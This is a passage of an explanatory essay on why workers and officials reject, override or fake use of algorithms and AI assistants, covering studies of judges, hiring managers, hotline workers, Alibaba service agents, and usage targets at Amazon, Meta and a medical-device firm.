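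People were less persuaded by evidence that an algorithm outperforms humans when they saw the task as subjective. Hospital managers may think a patient's deterioration can be judged from pulse and blood pressure, while a nurse may think judging it requires knowing how the patient usually looks. Accuracy figures would then do little to persuade her to rely on an algorithm, even if she believed them.

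The largest attempt to reconcile such findings is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis that pooled 163 studies comparing preferences for AI with preferences for humans, with more than 80,000 participants in total. Qin and colleagues argued that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than humans and the decision does not seem to need personalisation (attention to what is particular about the individual). Jackson Lu, a co-author, said in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people are averse to AI if either condition fails. MIT Sloan gives forecasting sales and identifying a painting's period as cases where people tend to prefer the AI.

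A sepsis alert would often fail to meet one or both conditions. In these terms, Melissa Beebe's objection about her patient's leukaemia was about personalisation. On this theory, a coding assistant should do better, since few people need their code to suit them personally.

The main weakness in Qin's test is that coders, not participants, rated how capable the AI seemed and how much personalisation each task needed. The analysis therefore links participants' choices to the coders' impressions of the setting. Perceived capability also changes as the technology changes, so a 2015 study may be a poor guide to how people would see the same task now.

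In another 2025 synthesis, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela are more sceptical that people have much general aversion to AI. They pooled 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. If the responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI would be less favourable than a randomly chosen response to the alternative about 56% of the time. They conclude that consumer resistance changes quickly, depends on context and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis covering more than 119,000 people, likewise lists capability among the main influences on acceptance. Unlike a nurse on shift, however, consumers can usually go elsewhere.

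### Fear of looking incompetent

In all of this research, people who reject an algorithm appear to doubt it or to prefer their own judgement. *Barriers to AI Adoption*, the field experiment on the freelance marketplace Upwork, separates doubt about the AI from worry about how using it looks to others. David Almog hired freelancers to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, clock or truck. They chose a category, saw the AI's suggestion and could switch if the two differed. Almog told them all that the AI was 85 per cent accurate and might miss some images that looked easy. He added the warning partly so that one obvious error would not put them off the AI, as it might have done in Dietvorst's studies.

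The job paid $10. Almog offered 30 per cent of the workers a second session at $20, using a human-resources specialist's scores to guide the choice. One group knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while the others knew that she would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All knew that she had instructions to judge who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

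| | Evaluator sees accuracy only | Evaluator also sees reliance on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when worker and AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

All workers had the same AI and the same information about its accuracy, so distrust cannot explain the difference between the columns. Observed workers were also no more selective about which suggestions they rejected. Almog simulated the unobserved workers discarding 14 per cent of their switches at random, and the loss of accuracy was almost the same as under observation.

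Workers' first answers were right about 55 per cent of the time, but anyone who took every suggestion would have scored 85 per cent. The unobserved workers fell 5.9 points short of that, through doubt about the AI, overconfidence or honest misjudgement of blurry pictures. Observation lowered scores by another 2.7 points, a little under a third of the total shortfall, and distrust may still explain much of the rest.

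*Barriers to AI Adoption* also gives a simple model of this choice, in which *q* is how sure the worker is of her own answer and *k* is the AI's accuracy. A worker who cares only about being right switches to the AI's answer whenever *q* is below *k*. If she expects the evaluator to mark her down for relying on the AI, she switches only when *q* is below *k* − *λ*, where *λ* is the accuracy she will give up to avoid looking dependent. With *k* at 85 per cent and *λ* at 10 points, a worker who is 80 per cent sure keeps her own answer even though the AI's is more likely to be right.

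The model also covers employers who reward visible use of the AI. The reward makes *λ* negative, and the worker then accepts suggestions she has good reason to think are wrong. Accuracy falls whether *λ* is positive or negative, because she no longer chooses the answer most likely to be right.

The workers' fear was reasonable. Almog later had 93 of them score profiles of other workers, and paid them partly according to how accurate a matched worker then proved to be. They still marked people down for using the AI, and three extra switches lowered a profile's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Telling some workers that the specialist already knew of their good record on the platform didn't make them rely on the AI more than the other observed workers did.

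### Is it a mistake to reject a better algorithm?

People often move from these experiments to the claim that staff who reject a better algorithm are making an error. The argument needs four premises:

1. The algorithm is more accurate than the person.
2. The person knows this, or has good evidence for it.
3. The algorithm's advantage on average carries over to the case in front of her.
4. Being accurate is what she has most reason to care about, because the outcome is hers to bear.

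Dietvorst and colleagues designed their experiments so that the model forecast better than people did. They cite a review of 136 studies of health and behaviour in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10 per cent on average. But an average over many algorithms is weak evidence of how accurate the one a hospital has bought will be, as Epic's first sepsis model showed.

Many of Dietvorst's participants had no strong evidence that the model was superior. Those who watched only the model saw that its forecasts of students' percentiles were off by about 23 points on average, but they had no human score to compare that with. Of the 90 people in study 1 who saw both model and human forecasts, 61 saw the model forecast more accurately, over just 15 forecasts. When money was at stake, the model came within five percentiles about 18% of the time and participants about 14%, a difference that few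 people would notice.

The evidence was much clearer in the state task, where the model made about half as much error as people did. Of the 99 people in study 3a who saw both forecasters, 92 saw the model do better. Among those 92, the drop in willingness to bet on the model was not statistically significant, although the larger replication found a significant drop. Only part of this research measures algorithm aversion under the strict definition, which requires people to know that the algorithm performs better.

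*In Praise of Computation* asked people to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings and found them about equally divided. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

In Dietvorst's experiments, the participants and the model had the same data. Participants in the student task rated themselves better than the model at detecting exceptions, but they had no way of learning anything about an applicant that the model lacked, whereas a nurse at the bedside can learn such things about a patient. Participants also had to use the model for all of their paid forecasts or none, so the studies could not show whether people can tell its good forecasts from its bad ones. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect model if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

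Workers in Almog's experiment could decide image by image whether to accept the AI's suggestion. Nearly a quarter of those whose reliance on the AI was private beat its 85 per cent accuracy. They could have done that only by rejecting some of its suggestions and being right, so a policy of accepting every suggestion would have made them less accurate.

In Dietvorst's laboratory, a participant who bet badly lost a little of her own money and nobody blamed her. At work, if a nurse overrides a correct alert, any harm falls on the patient, and if she follows a wrong one, her colleagues may think less of her judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting a person. *Barriers to AI Adoption* cites a 2025 study in which physicians thought less of the clinical skills of peers who relied on generative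 AI.

The argument succeeds for the people in study 3b who saw the model forecast better and still tied their bonus to their own forecasts. They had good evidence, no private information and nothing at stake except that bonus, which averaged 49 cents for the model's forecast and 30 cents for a participant's. For a nurse, the later premises are often false even when the first is true. She may also reject a correct alert for reasons that make sense for her but are bad for her patient, which is not an error in judging the algorithm.

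### A boss, a job and colleagues

No participant in these experiments was ordered to use the algorithm. Dietvorst's and Logg's participants chose freely and were accountable to no one. The specialist in the Upwork study had some power over the workers, but she was told to care only about accuracy. A manager who enforces a mandate may judge employees on whether they use AI, as Shopify's reviews do, and employees then have to weigh looking dependent on AI against looking disobedient.

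Nobody's livelihood was at risk either. An Upwork worker could lose at most a $20 job, whereas the engineers at Coinbase could lose their posts. A threat to one's own role may matter. Participants were more willing to bet on Dietvorst's model against a stranger's forecasts than against their own, and the researchers suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whom an algorithm threatens to replace. Logg and colleagues found the same gap but attribute it to overconfidence. The difference matters at work because an overconfident forecaster might change her mind on seeing her own error rate, while someone who fears for her job might become more resistant. Neither experiment can distinguish between these explanations, because the model didn't threaten the participants' jobs.

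The experiments were also short. Dietvorst's participants saw at most 15 forecasts before they chose, and the Upwork session took about half an hour, with the effect of being observed staying steady throughout. A nurse may work with the same alert for years, and its false alarms are easier for her to recognize than its correct warnings. She finds out quickly about a false alarm, because she walks to the bedside and the patient is fine. When a correct alert leads to early treatment, the patient may never become seriously ill, and the episode can look much like a false alarm. She might therefore get worse feedback than Dietvorst's participants, who saw the true answer every time.

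Finally, participants worked alone, whereas staff on a ward tell each other about absurdly wrong alerts, so a nurse can lose confidence in a system because of errors she never saw. Her colleagues can also see whether she follows the alerts. The Upwork freelancers rated each other lower for relying on AI, even though they were strangers and had a financial stake in accuracy.

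## Overriding recommendations at work

Many employers show staff a recommendation on every case and leave them free to reject it, partly because unsupervised algorithms can make mistakes that hardly any person would. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* mentions automated pricing that put a $23 million price on a textbook, and another failure that priced thousands of products at a penny and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. An employee who can override the system should catch errors like these, but she can also reject correct recommendations, and in most cases it is much less obvious whether the system is wrong.

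An employer usually has only a log of what the system recommended and what the employee did. The easiest figure to calculate from it is the override rate, the share of recommendations that staff reject. Like the dismissal rate for hospital alerts, the override rate does not reliably show whether staff were right.

### Two judges with the same override rate

Suppose a court uses a score to predict which defendants will reoffend if released before trial. Two judges each see 1,000 defendants rated as safe, and each detains 300 anyway, an override rate of 30 per cent.

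| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants rated safe | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 700 | 700 |
| Released and arrested again | 35 | 35 |
| Detained against the score | 300 | 300 |
| Detained, but would have been arrested again if released | 120 | 6 |

Of the people Judge A detained, 40 per cent would have been arrested again, compared with 5 per cent of those she released, so she must have noticed something that the score missed. Only 2 per cent of the people Judge B detained would have been arrested again, so he would have done better by picking 300 people at random. But nobody can observe the last row of the table, and the two judges are identical on every figure the court can collect.

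The selective labels problem arises because a judge's own decisions determine which defendants get a label. A label is a recorded outcome, in this case whether the defendant was arrested again. The court can learn whether a safe rating was right only if the judge releases the defendant, because someone in detention has no chance to offend.

An analyst can reasonably use the re-arrest rate of released defendants to estimate the rate for detained defendants with the same rating only if the judges knew nothing relevant beyond the score. Whether they did is what the analyst is trying to find out. Of the released defendants, 5 per cent were arrested again. Applying that rate to the detained gives 15 arrests for each judge, which implies that each locked up 285 people needlessly. For Judge A, the true number of arrests is 120.

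The court can't work out how accurate the score is. If every defendant rated safe had gone free, 15.5 per cent of Judge A's would have been arrested again, but only 4.1 per cent of Judge B's. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a survey of 39 papers in *Management Science*, describes a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which this uncertainty can last indefinitely. In the model, people in high-stakes jobs keep overriding a machine because their own decisions prevent them from finding out whether it is better than they are.

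If a judge releases someone the tool rated dangerous and he offends, everyone can find out. Many of the Virginia judges interviewed for *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than detaining someone who would not have. A judge who wants to protect her career therefore has a reason to override the tool by detaining people it rated low risk, since nobody can check whether they would have offended.

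To judge overrides fairly, researchers have to find situations in which chance or accident supplied some of the missing outcomes.

### Hiring against a test

Employers have the same gap in their records, because they don't see how rejected applicants would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the rating but did not require them to follow it.

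Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better rating went unhired. They divided the count by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and vacancies. The average rate was 22 per cent.

In the study's model, a manager makes more exceptions if she is biased or mistaken, but also if she has good information that the test lacks. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by looking at the quality of her hires, not her exception rate alone. If managers overrode the test only when they knew better, those who did so most often should have made the best hires.

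Managers who overrode the hiring test more often made worse hires. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location who faced similar applicants. When a manager's exception rate (how often she overrode the test) was one standard deviation higher, or about ten percentage points, her recruits left about 6 per cent sooner. Early departures are costly in this job because recruits spend their first weeks in paid training and the median recruit leaves after 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened job tenure by about a quarter on average, but the gain was less than half as large at locations whose exception rate was one standard deviation above the mean.

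The researchers found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people, which could have been a reason to accept shorter tenure. They had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of recruits.

Some applicants whom a manager had passed over got a job in a later month, so their length of stay could be compared with that of the applicants hired ahead of them. Greens stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The difference was clearer when managers had chosen a red, with the passed-over greens staying roughly 14 per cent longer than the red and the passed-over yellows roughly 12 per cent longer. The comparison may overstate the test's accuracy somewhat, because a manager eventually hired these applicants and may have seen more in them than in those who never got a job.

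The data also didn't record job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green applicant had turned the job down would count as an exception. This would have been less common in groups with enough greens to fill every vacancy, and the pattern held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at those groups.

The managers who made the most exceptions did worse on average, but some of their exceptions may have been right. They generally did not supervise the people they hired, so it was hard for them to learn which ones. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might limit managers' discretion, but warn that this could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of the better ones.

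### New products and old ones

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car-parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions. Their overrides significantly reduced the profitability of those decisions overall. They increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining ones.

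This is probably because the tool learns from past sales. It has plenty of data on a part that has sold for ten years but little on one that came out last spring, even though a merchant may already know which garages are asking for the new part. An override rate averaged over all products would combine useful corrections with harmful ones.

In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, however, profits were 4.92 per cent higher when merchants could adjust the sales forecast used by an inventory algorithm than when it ran without their adjustments (Kesavan and colleagues, 2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*). According to the Management Science survey, the merchants helped most with high-margin products, products with little sales history and those from large suppliers.

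The difference may lie in what the merchants could change, because in the second experiment they corrected the forecast and left the algorithm to work out what to stock. Someone can know that demand is about to rise and still be bad at working out how much to order. The survey describes eight experiments by Flicker whose results are consistent with this explanation. Software that took managers' forecasts, corrected them for bias and calculated orders from them outperformed both the managers' own orders and the algorithmic benchmarks.

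*Forecast value added in demand planning* pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially large ones. A possible explanation is that planners raise forecasts out of optimism and lower them mainly when they have bad news about a product.

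Inertia can also waste useful information. In a hotel pricing study by Garcia and colleagues, also covered in the survey, managers had information that the pricing algorithm lacked. But leaving a price alone took almost no effort, so they changed prices too rarely, and the hotels lost more from this than they gained from the managers' knowledge. Many recommendations would appear in the log as rejected, although the managers may have had no objection to most of them.

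### A fault in a child-welfare score

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing the call workers on its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. The workers decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending someone to investigate. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home reached 18, the software marked the case as a mandatory screen-in, but a worker could still close it with a supervisor's approval.

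The county later discovered that a technical fault had put wrong values, often zeros, into the calculation. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or close to it, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores on the screen with recalculated scores that workers should have seen. Researchers could not have set up this test themselves, because it would be unethical to show call workers false scores deliberately.

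Workers investigated 66 per cent of all cases marked mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those marked mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Workers investigated cases that should have been mandatory about equally often whatever score appeared, even when the displayed score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low.

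The investigators' findings support the workers' choices. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15 per cent of the others. Selective labels limit this evidence too, since nobody visited the families whose calls the workers had closed.

The tool influenced the workers' decisions. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it was introduced, but the share of cases qualifying as mandatory that they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. They also departed from the tool's score more often when it was wrong, so their reliance on it was close to calibrated.

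But workers did not catch every error, and they still investigated more than half of the cases wrongly marked mandatory. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since a case that should have scored 17 is hardly low-risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues also used the corrected score as their standard, so their results show that workers could often recover what the tool would have displayed without the fault. The results are weaker evidence that workers can spot the errors the tool makes when it runs as designed.

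De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers heard the call and could look up the family's records directly, so they could still see information that the calculation had recorded as zero. They had also done the job for years without a score, and the researchers ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. The tool didn't explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the records.

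### Overriding in pursuit of a different goal

The hotline workers and the county broadly agreed on the purpose of the score, but judges in Virginia wanted partly different things from the designers of a risk assessment used in their courts. In the early 2000s, the state began to score people convicted of nonviolent felonies so that judges could divert those at low risk from jail or prison. Judges kept the final decision, and fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it.

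Stevenson and Doleac measured the score's influence by comparing offenders on either side of the cutoff for a diversion recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be imprisoned than those who just missed, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Since the two groups were almost alike in risk, the recommendation must have caused most of the difference. But the overall rate of imprisonment for nonviolent offenders did not change, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

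One reason was the judges' leniency towards the young. Youth is among the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants had high risk scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less culpable. After the risk assessment arrived, young defendants' chance of imprisonment rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

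A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old with a high risk score may agree that he is likely to offend again. She disagrees with the tool's designers about how to weigh the harm of punishing him against the harm of another crime, much as a nurse may weigh harms differently from her managers. Whether she is right is a moral question about punishment, and data on reoffending cannot settle it. According to the version of the study published in 2024, strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

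This also affects estimates of how much courts would gain by following algorithms. Stevenson and Doleac cite a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which letting an algorithm decide pretrial detention could cut crime by up to 24 per cent without increasing the jail population. Stevenson and Doleac argue that such research may overestimate how often judges make prediction errors, because some of the apparent errors are deliberate leniency.

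Racial disparities also grew in the Virginia courts where the score had the most influence, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite similar evidence from Kentucky, where judges overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was black. They found no such pattern among the hotline workers in Allegheny County.

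Differences in goals also matter in commercial settings. A ride-hailing platform may recommend that an idle driver move to another district to improve service across the city, but the driver cares about her own next fare. *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied recommendations of this kind on a large Asian platform. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation if it conflicted with their own experience of that place and time, or if other drivers were doing something else.

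Copying other drivers may be a poor way to find passengers, but a driver's own experience of a district is evidence. Liu and colleagues found that drivers who had more experience, or who had gotten good results from the algorithm, copied their peers less and followed the algorithm's advice more. This pattern fits drivers learning how useful the advice is to them better than it fits a fixed dislike of algorithms.

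Workers can also reject advice because following it is a nuisance. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (2021), Kawaguchi gave workers who stock drinks machines in Japan an algorithm's advice on which products to put in each machine. They had an incentive to increase sales but were reluctant to follow the advice, and most blamed the extra work it created. If changing a machine's products takes an hour and brings in a few more sales, a worker can believe the algorithm and sensibly leave the machine alone, though the company might see this as lost revenue.

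The workers became more willing to follow the algorithm's advice once it took account of their own sales forecasts. This may have been because they had a say in the result or because their forecasts improved the advice.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) lists a 2022 warehouse study by Sun and colleagues among those in which workers reduced an algorithm's value by departing from its instructions. The Management Science survey cites the same study as evidence that improving the algorithm can reduce such resistance. Workers also override instructions that are awkward to carry out, though managers who see many overrides often look first for something wrong with the workers.

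### Customer-service agents at Alibaba

Most of these systems made predictions or calculated quantities, whereas generative AI writes text that an employee can send, edit or ignore. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that recorded what customer-service agents at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba did with such text. The experiment followed 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them saw an AI assistant's suggested diagnosis of each customer's problem and a proposed solution.

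Agents used a suggestion in only 21.5 per cent of chats. Almost 18 per cent of those with access never used one, while 6 per cent used one in every chat. They could send a suggestion with a single click, so a recorded use does not prove that the agent had read it carefully. Usage rose over the four weeks.

On average, agents with access to the assistant identified problems 7.9 per cent faster and got slightly better ratings, but customers came back with the same problem just as often. The effects varied widely between agents, whom Ni and colleagues divided into fifths by their earlier customer ratings.

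| | Lowest-rated fifth | Highest-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chats in which they used a suggestion | 39.3% | 18.3% |
| Effect of access on customer rating (1–5 scale) | +0.81 | −0.28 |
| Use when the AI's diagnosis matched the agent's final one | 40.4% | 19.7% |
| Use when it did not match | 37.0% | 15.5% |

The best agents used the assistant least, and using it made their service worse. Their customers were also slightly more likely to come back with the same problem within three days. An executive looking at the usage figures might have singled out these agents for extra training or a reprimand, even though they had more reason than anyone to ignore the suggestions.

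It is less certain why the assistant harmed top agents. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and when top agents used the assistant, they seem to have spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly in the current one, though the evidence for the extra time away is statistically weak. Ni and colleagues found little evidence that these agents received worse suggestions or relied on them too much.

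Ni and colleagues randomised access to the assistant, so a comparable group worked without it. This avoids the selective labels problem when estimating the average effect. However, agents with access still chose when to use the assistant, so the experiment can't show whether any particular rejection was right.

The bottom two rows of the table give a rough idea of how selective the agents were. Agents in both groups used suggestions only three or four percentage points more often when the suggested diagnosis matched their own final one. This gap may understate how well they judged the suggestions, because one with the right diagnosis can still be clumsily worded, and an agent who already knows the answer loses little by typing it herself. But there is little sign that they carefully sorted good advice from bad. The top agents' usage was low because they rejected most suggestions, whether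 or not the diagnosis matched.

Balakrishnan and colleagues describe a similar habit in laboratory forecasting tasks, which the Management Science survey also covers. People tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they had useful information the algorithm lacked. They therefore relied on the algorithm too much when they had such information and too little when they did not. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem, because they could then see whether their own information was new.

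Qi and Wang cite a 2026 customer-service study in which AI made chats more efficient but substantially lowered customer ratings. In a field experiment on loan applications, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that evaluators working with an algorithm did better than either did alone. The evaluators gained most when they looked for inconsistencies in the algorithm's output and overrode it because of them.

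## Pretended use and usage targets

Alibaba's customer-service agents could ignore their AI assistant without penalty, so the company's usage figures showed roughly how often agents wanted the assistant's help. Once an employer sets a minimum for use, usage figures no longer show this. A programmer who finds a coding assistant useless can meet the minimum by giving it pointless work, which is often easier than telling a manager that the tool is no good.

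### Leaderboards and tokens

Employers' targets in 2026 included log-ins, time spent on AI platforms and tokens used. A token is about three-quarters of a word, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). For a few months, heavy token use was a mark of status in Silicon Valley. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that process tokens, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

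Amazon wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week. PYMNTS's *Amazon Workers Say Pressure Leads to Needless AI Use*, which relays a Financial Times report, cites employees who said colleagues were having AI agents do unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts. Amazon had told staff that the counts would not affect performance reviews, but Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, notes that several employees suspected managers of looking anyway. A number can become a target if staff believe managers are watching it, even if official policy says otherwise.

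These accounts are anonymous and secondhand, and they don't show how many people took part. But Amazon's response suggests the problem was real. According to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, the company shut down Kirorank, an internal ranking of AI use that employees had built. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that inflated use had cost Amazon money, and Fortune (2026) quotes him asking them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

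An employee at Meta built a similar leaderboard, which ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers and recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 700 million tokens per worker, or 530 million words, which would take about four years to read non-stop at 250 words a minute. Much of this was probably text that AI agents read and reread while working on code, and some of it was surely useful. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and had become five to ten times as productive. The leaderboard could not distinguish that engineer from someone whose agents used as many tokens but accomplished little.

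By July, many companies had become less keen to reward heavy use, mainly because of the cost. A Bain consultant told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month, was more than any general manager had planned for. If cost was the main objection, companies had less reason to drop cheaper measures such as log-ins, which are just as easy to inflate. In November, a Washington Post article quoted on Slashdot still reported token targets at some employers.

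### Two hundred queries a month

The best evidence on how people meet a usage target comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Chinese medical-device company that let researchers read what its staff typed. In March 2025, the company, called MedTech in the study, gave its non-production employees an AI assistant that could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. Only 14.8 per cent tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then ordered all of them, about 5,000 people, to submit at least 200 queries a month. Those who missed the target once would get a warning, and those who kept missing it would be fined 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay.

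More people used the assistant after the order, and by the end of June 59.1 per cent had done so at least once. The mandate covered the whole company at the same time, so there is no comparison group to show how many would have started without it. About two in five had never submitted a query, and some of them may have preferred paying the fine to making the effort.

Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12 per cent submitted exactly 200 queries and 95 per cent submitted no more than 220. Activity was low for the first half of the month and more than doubled in the last few working days. Gong and colleagues classed 31 per cent of queries as low quality, either because they exactly repeated one the same employee had already sent that month or because a language model judged them personal or off-task.

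The repeats clustered near the monthly deadline, which is hard to explain if they were all honest attempts to get a better answer, though some may have been. The figure probably understates the padding, because the researchers' method counts a sensible product question as real work even if the salesperson asked it only to raise her count and never read the answer.

Cutting a usage target should remove mostly invented queries if employees want only to comply. An employee with 50 questions a month that the assistant can usefully answer would have to invent 150 more to meet a target of 200, but only 50 to meet a target of 100. She would ask the same 50 useful questions either way. A colleague with 120 useful questions would invent 80 under the higher target and none under the lower one.

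MedTech tested this by accident. After branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, headquarters halved the target in July 2025, but some branches read the memo announcing the change as only a guideline. Nineteen branches switched at once, others followed later, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. This let Gong and colleagues compare staff under the two targets in the same months.

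| Effect of the lower target, per employee per month | Change |
|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 (30%) |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 (not statistically significant) |
| Sales, for sales staff only | +7% |

About 90 per cent of the lost queries were repeated or off-task. Employees whose counts had clustered around 200 also asked fewer work-related questions after the change, which suggests that some of those questions had been padding too. But the number of queries with the top score for job relevance rose by 11.5 a month. The calculation above does not predict that rise, but inventing questions may have left employees less time to ask good ones.

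The sales result is based on just over 500 people in eight branches. It held up in further statistical tests, but the researchers can't say whether sales staff sold more because they wasted less time, asked better questions or no longer spent the end of the month catching up on their quota. Even so, MedTech's usage figures fell by 30 per cent while the work the queries were supposed to support got better, if anything. An executive who saw only the query count would have concluded that the lower target was a mistake.

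Staff who had tried the assistant voluntarily before the mandate also sent fewer repeated and off-task queries once the target fell. So padding does not prove that a person dislikes the tool. Someone may find it useful 60 times a month and still have to invent 140 queries to reach a target of 200.

### From log-ins to decisions

Suppose the invented hospital gives 100 discharge planners an AI assistant that recommends where each patient should go after leaving the ward. Each planner has one patient to place this week, and managers expect everyone to use the assistant.

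| What the planners do | Number | What the hospital must record to know this | On the dashboard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in | 95 | Log-ins | Yes |
| Use the assistant on a real task | 60 | What each planner typed, and whether it concerned a patient | Rarely |
| Keep the output | 30 | The final plan alongside the recommendation | Sometimes |
| Decide differently because of it | 12 | What the planner would have decided without it | No |

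The dashboard shows 95 per cent adoption, but managers who treat that figure as the system's influence on patients' care overestimate it about eightfold.

Pretended use accounts for only part of the gap. Of the 35 planners who logged in but did no real work with the assistant, some were padding their usage figures, while others opened it, saw nothing helpful and closed it. The 30 who tried it on their patient and discarded the output were overriding it. Another 18 kept a recommendation that matched what they would have done anyway, which may have saved them some typing. The 12 changed decisions were not necessarily better, since a planner can abandon a good plan for a worse recommendation.

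The last row is the hardest to fill in, because nobody can observe the decision a planner would have made without the assistant. The hospital could estimate the number by giving the assistant to a random half of the planners and comparing the two groups' plans, much as Alibaba did with its customer-service agents. Few employers run such a comparison when they can count log-ins at no cost.

If managers then demand 20 queries a week from each planner, log-ins may reach 100 and the query count will rise sharply. The 12 may stay the same, or fall if planners have less time for their patients.

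The US Defense Department has published numbers of the kind in the first row for GenAI.mil, a portal that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. In September 2026, the portal had more than 2 million users in one week, and the Pentagon counted about half a million "power users". These figures show that the portal works and has impressive reach, and that a great many people across a huge organisation choose to use it or feel they should.

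The usage figures don't show what people asked, whether they kept the answers or whether any decision improved. The power-user figure is somewhat more informative, since it presumably reflects repeated or heavy use, but at MedTech the target inflated heavy use. The figures aren't evidence of distrust either, because a light user, such as a mechanic who asks GenAI.mil one question a week, may rely on the answer completely.

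### Asking people whether they fake it

Logs don't show workers' intentions, so several companies have asked workers directly. The figure that circulated most in 2026, that 13 per cent of workers have faked AI use, comes from a June 2026 survey of 1,005 employed Americans by Software Finder, a business that helps companies compare and choose software. The 13 per cent said they had pretended to use AI while doing the task by hand.

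The published method lists the respondents' ages, sexes and industries, but not how the company recruited them. It mentions no weighting to match the wider workforce and no margin of error. Millennials made up 57 per cent of the sample. The 13 per cent is a share of all respondents, including any whose employers set no target, and does not separate people who pretended once from those who do it every day. The figure is reasonable evidence that faking happens, but it is a poor guide to how common faking is where use is compulsory.

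The question also didn't cover every kind of pretended use. A MedTech employee who sent the same query 40 times on the last day of the month could truthfully have answered no, because they had technically used the AI.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, attributes the 13 per cent to "AI shame" and also covers a separate survey by the AI company Writer on sabotage. Software Finder's other results point more towards pressure. Of its respondents, 39 per cent had felt pushed to appear engaged with a tool they rarely used. The share was 43 per cent in organisations with at least 250 workers and 21 per cent in the smallest ones, where managers can probably see who uses which tools. About a quarter of respondents would be uncomfortable telling their manager that they would rather not use a new AI tool. Only 6 per cent thought their managers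 had a very accurate idea of how often staff used such tools.

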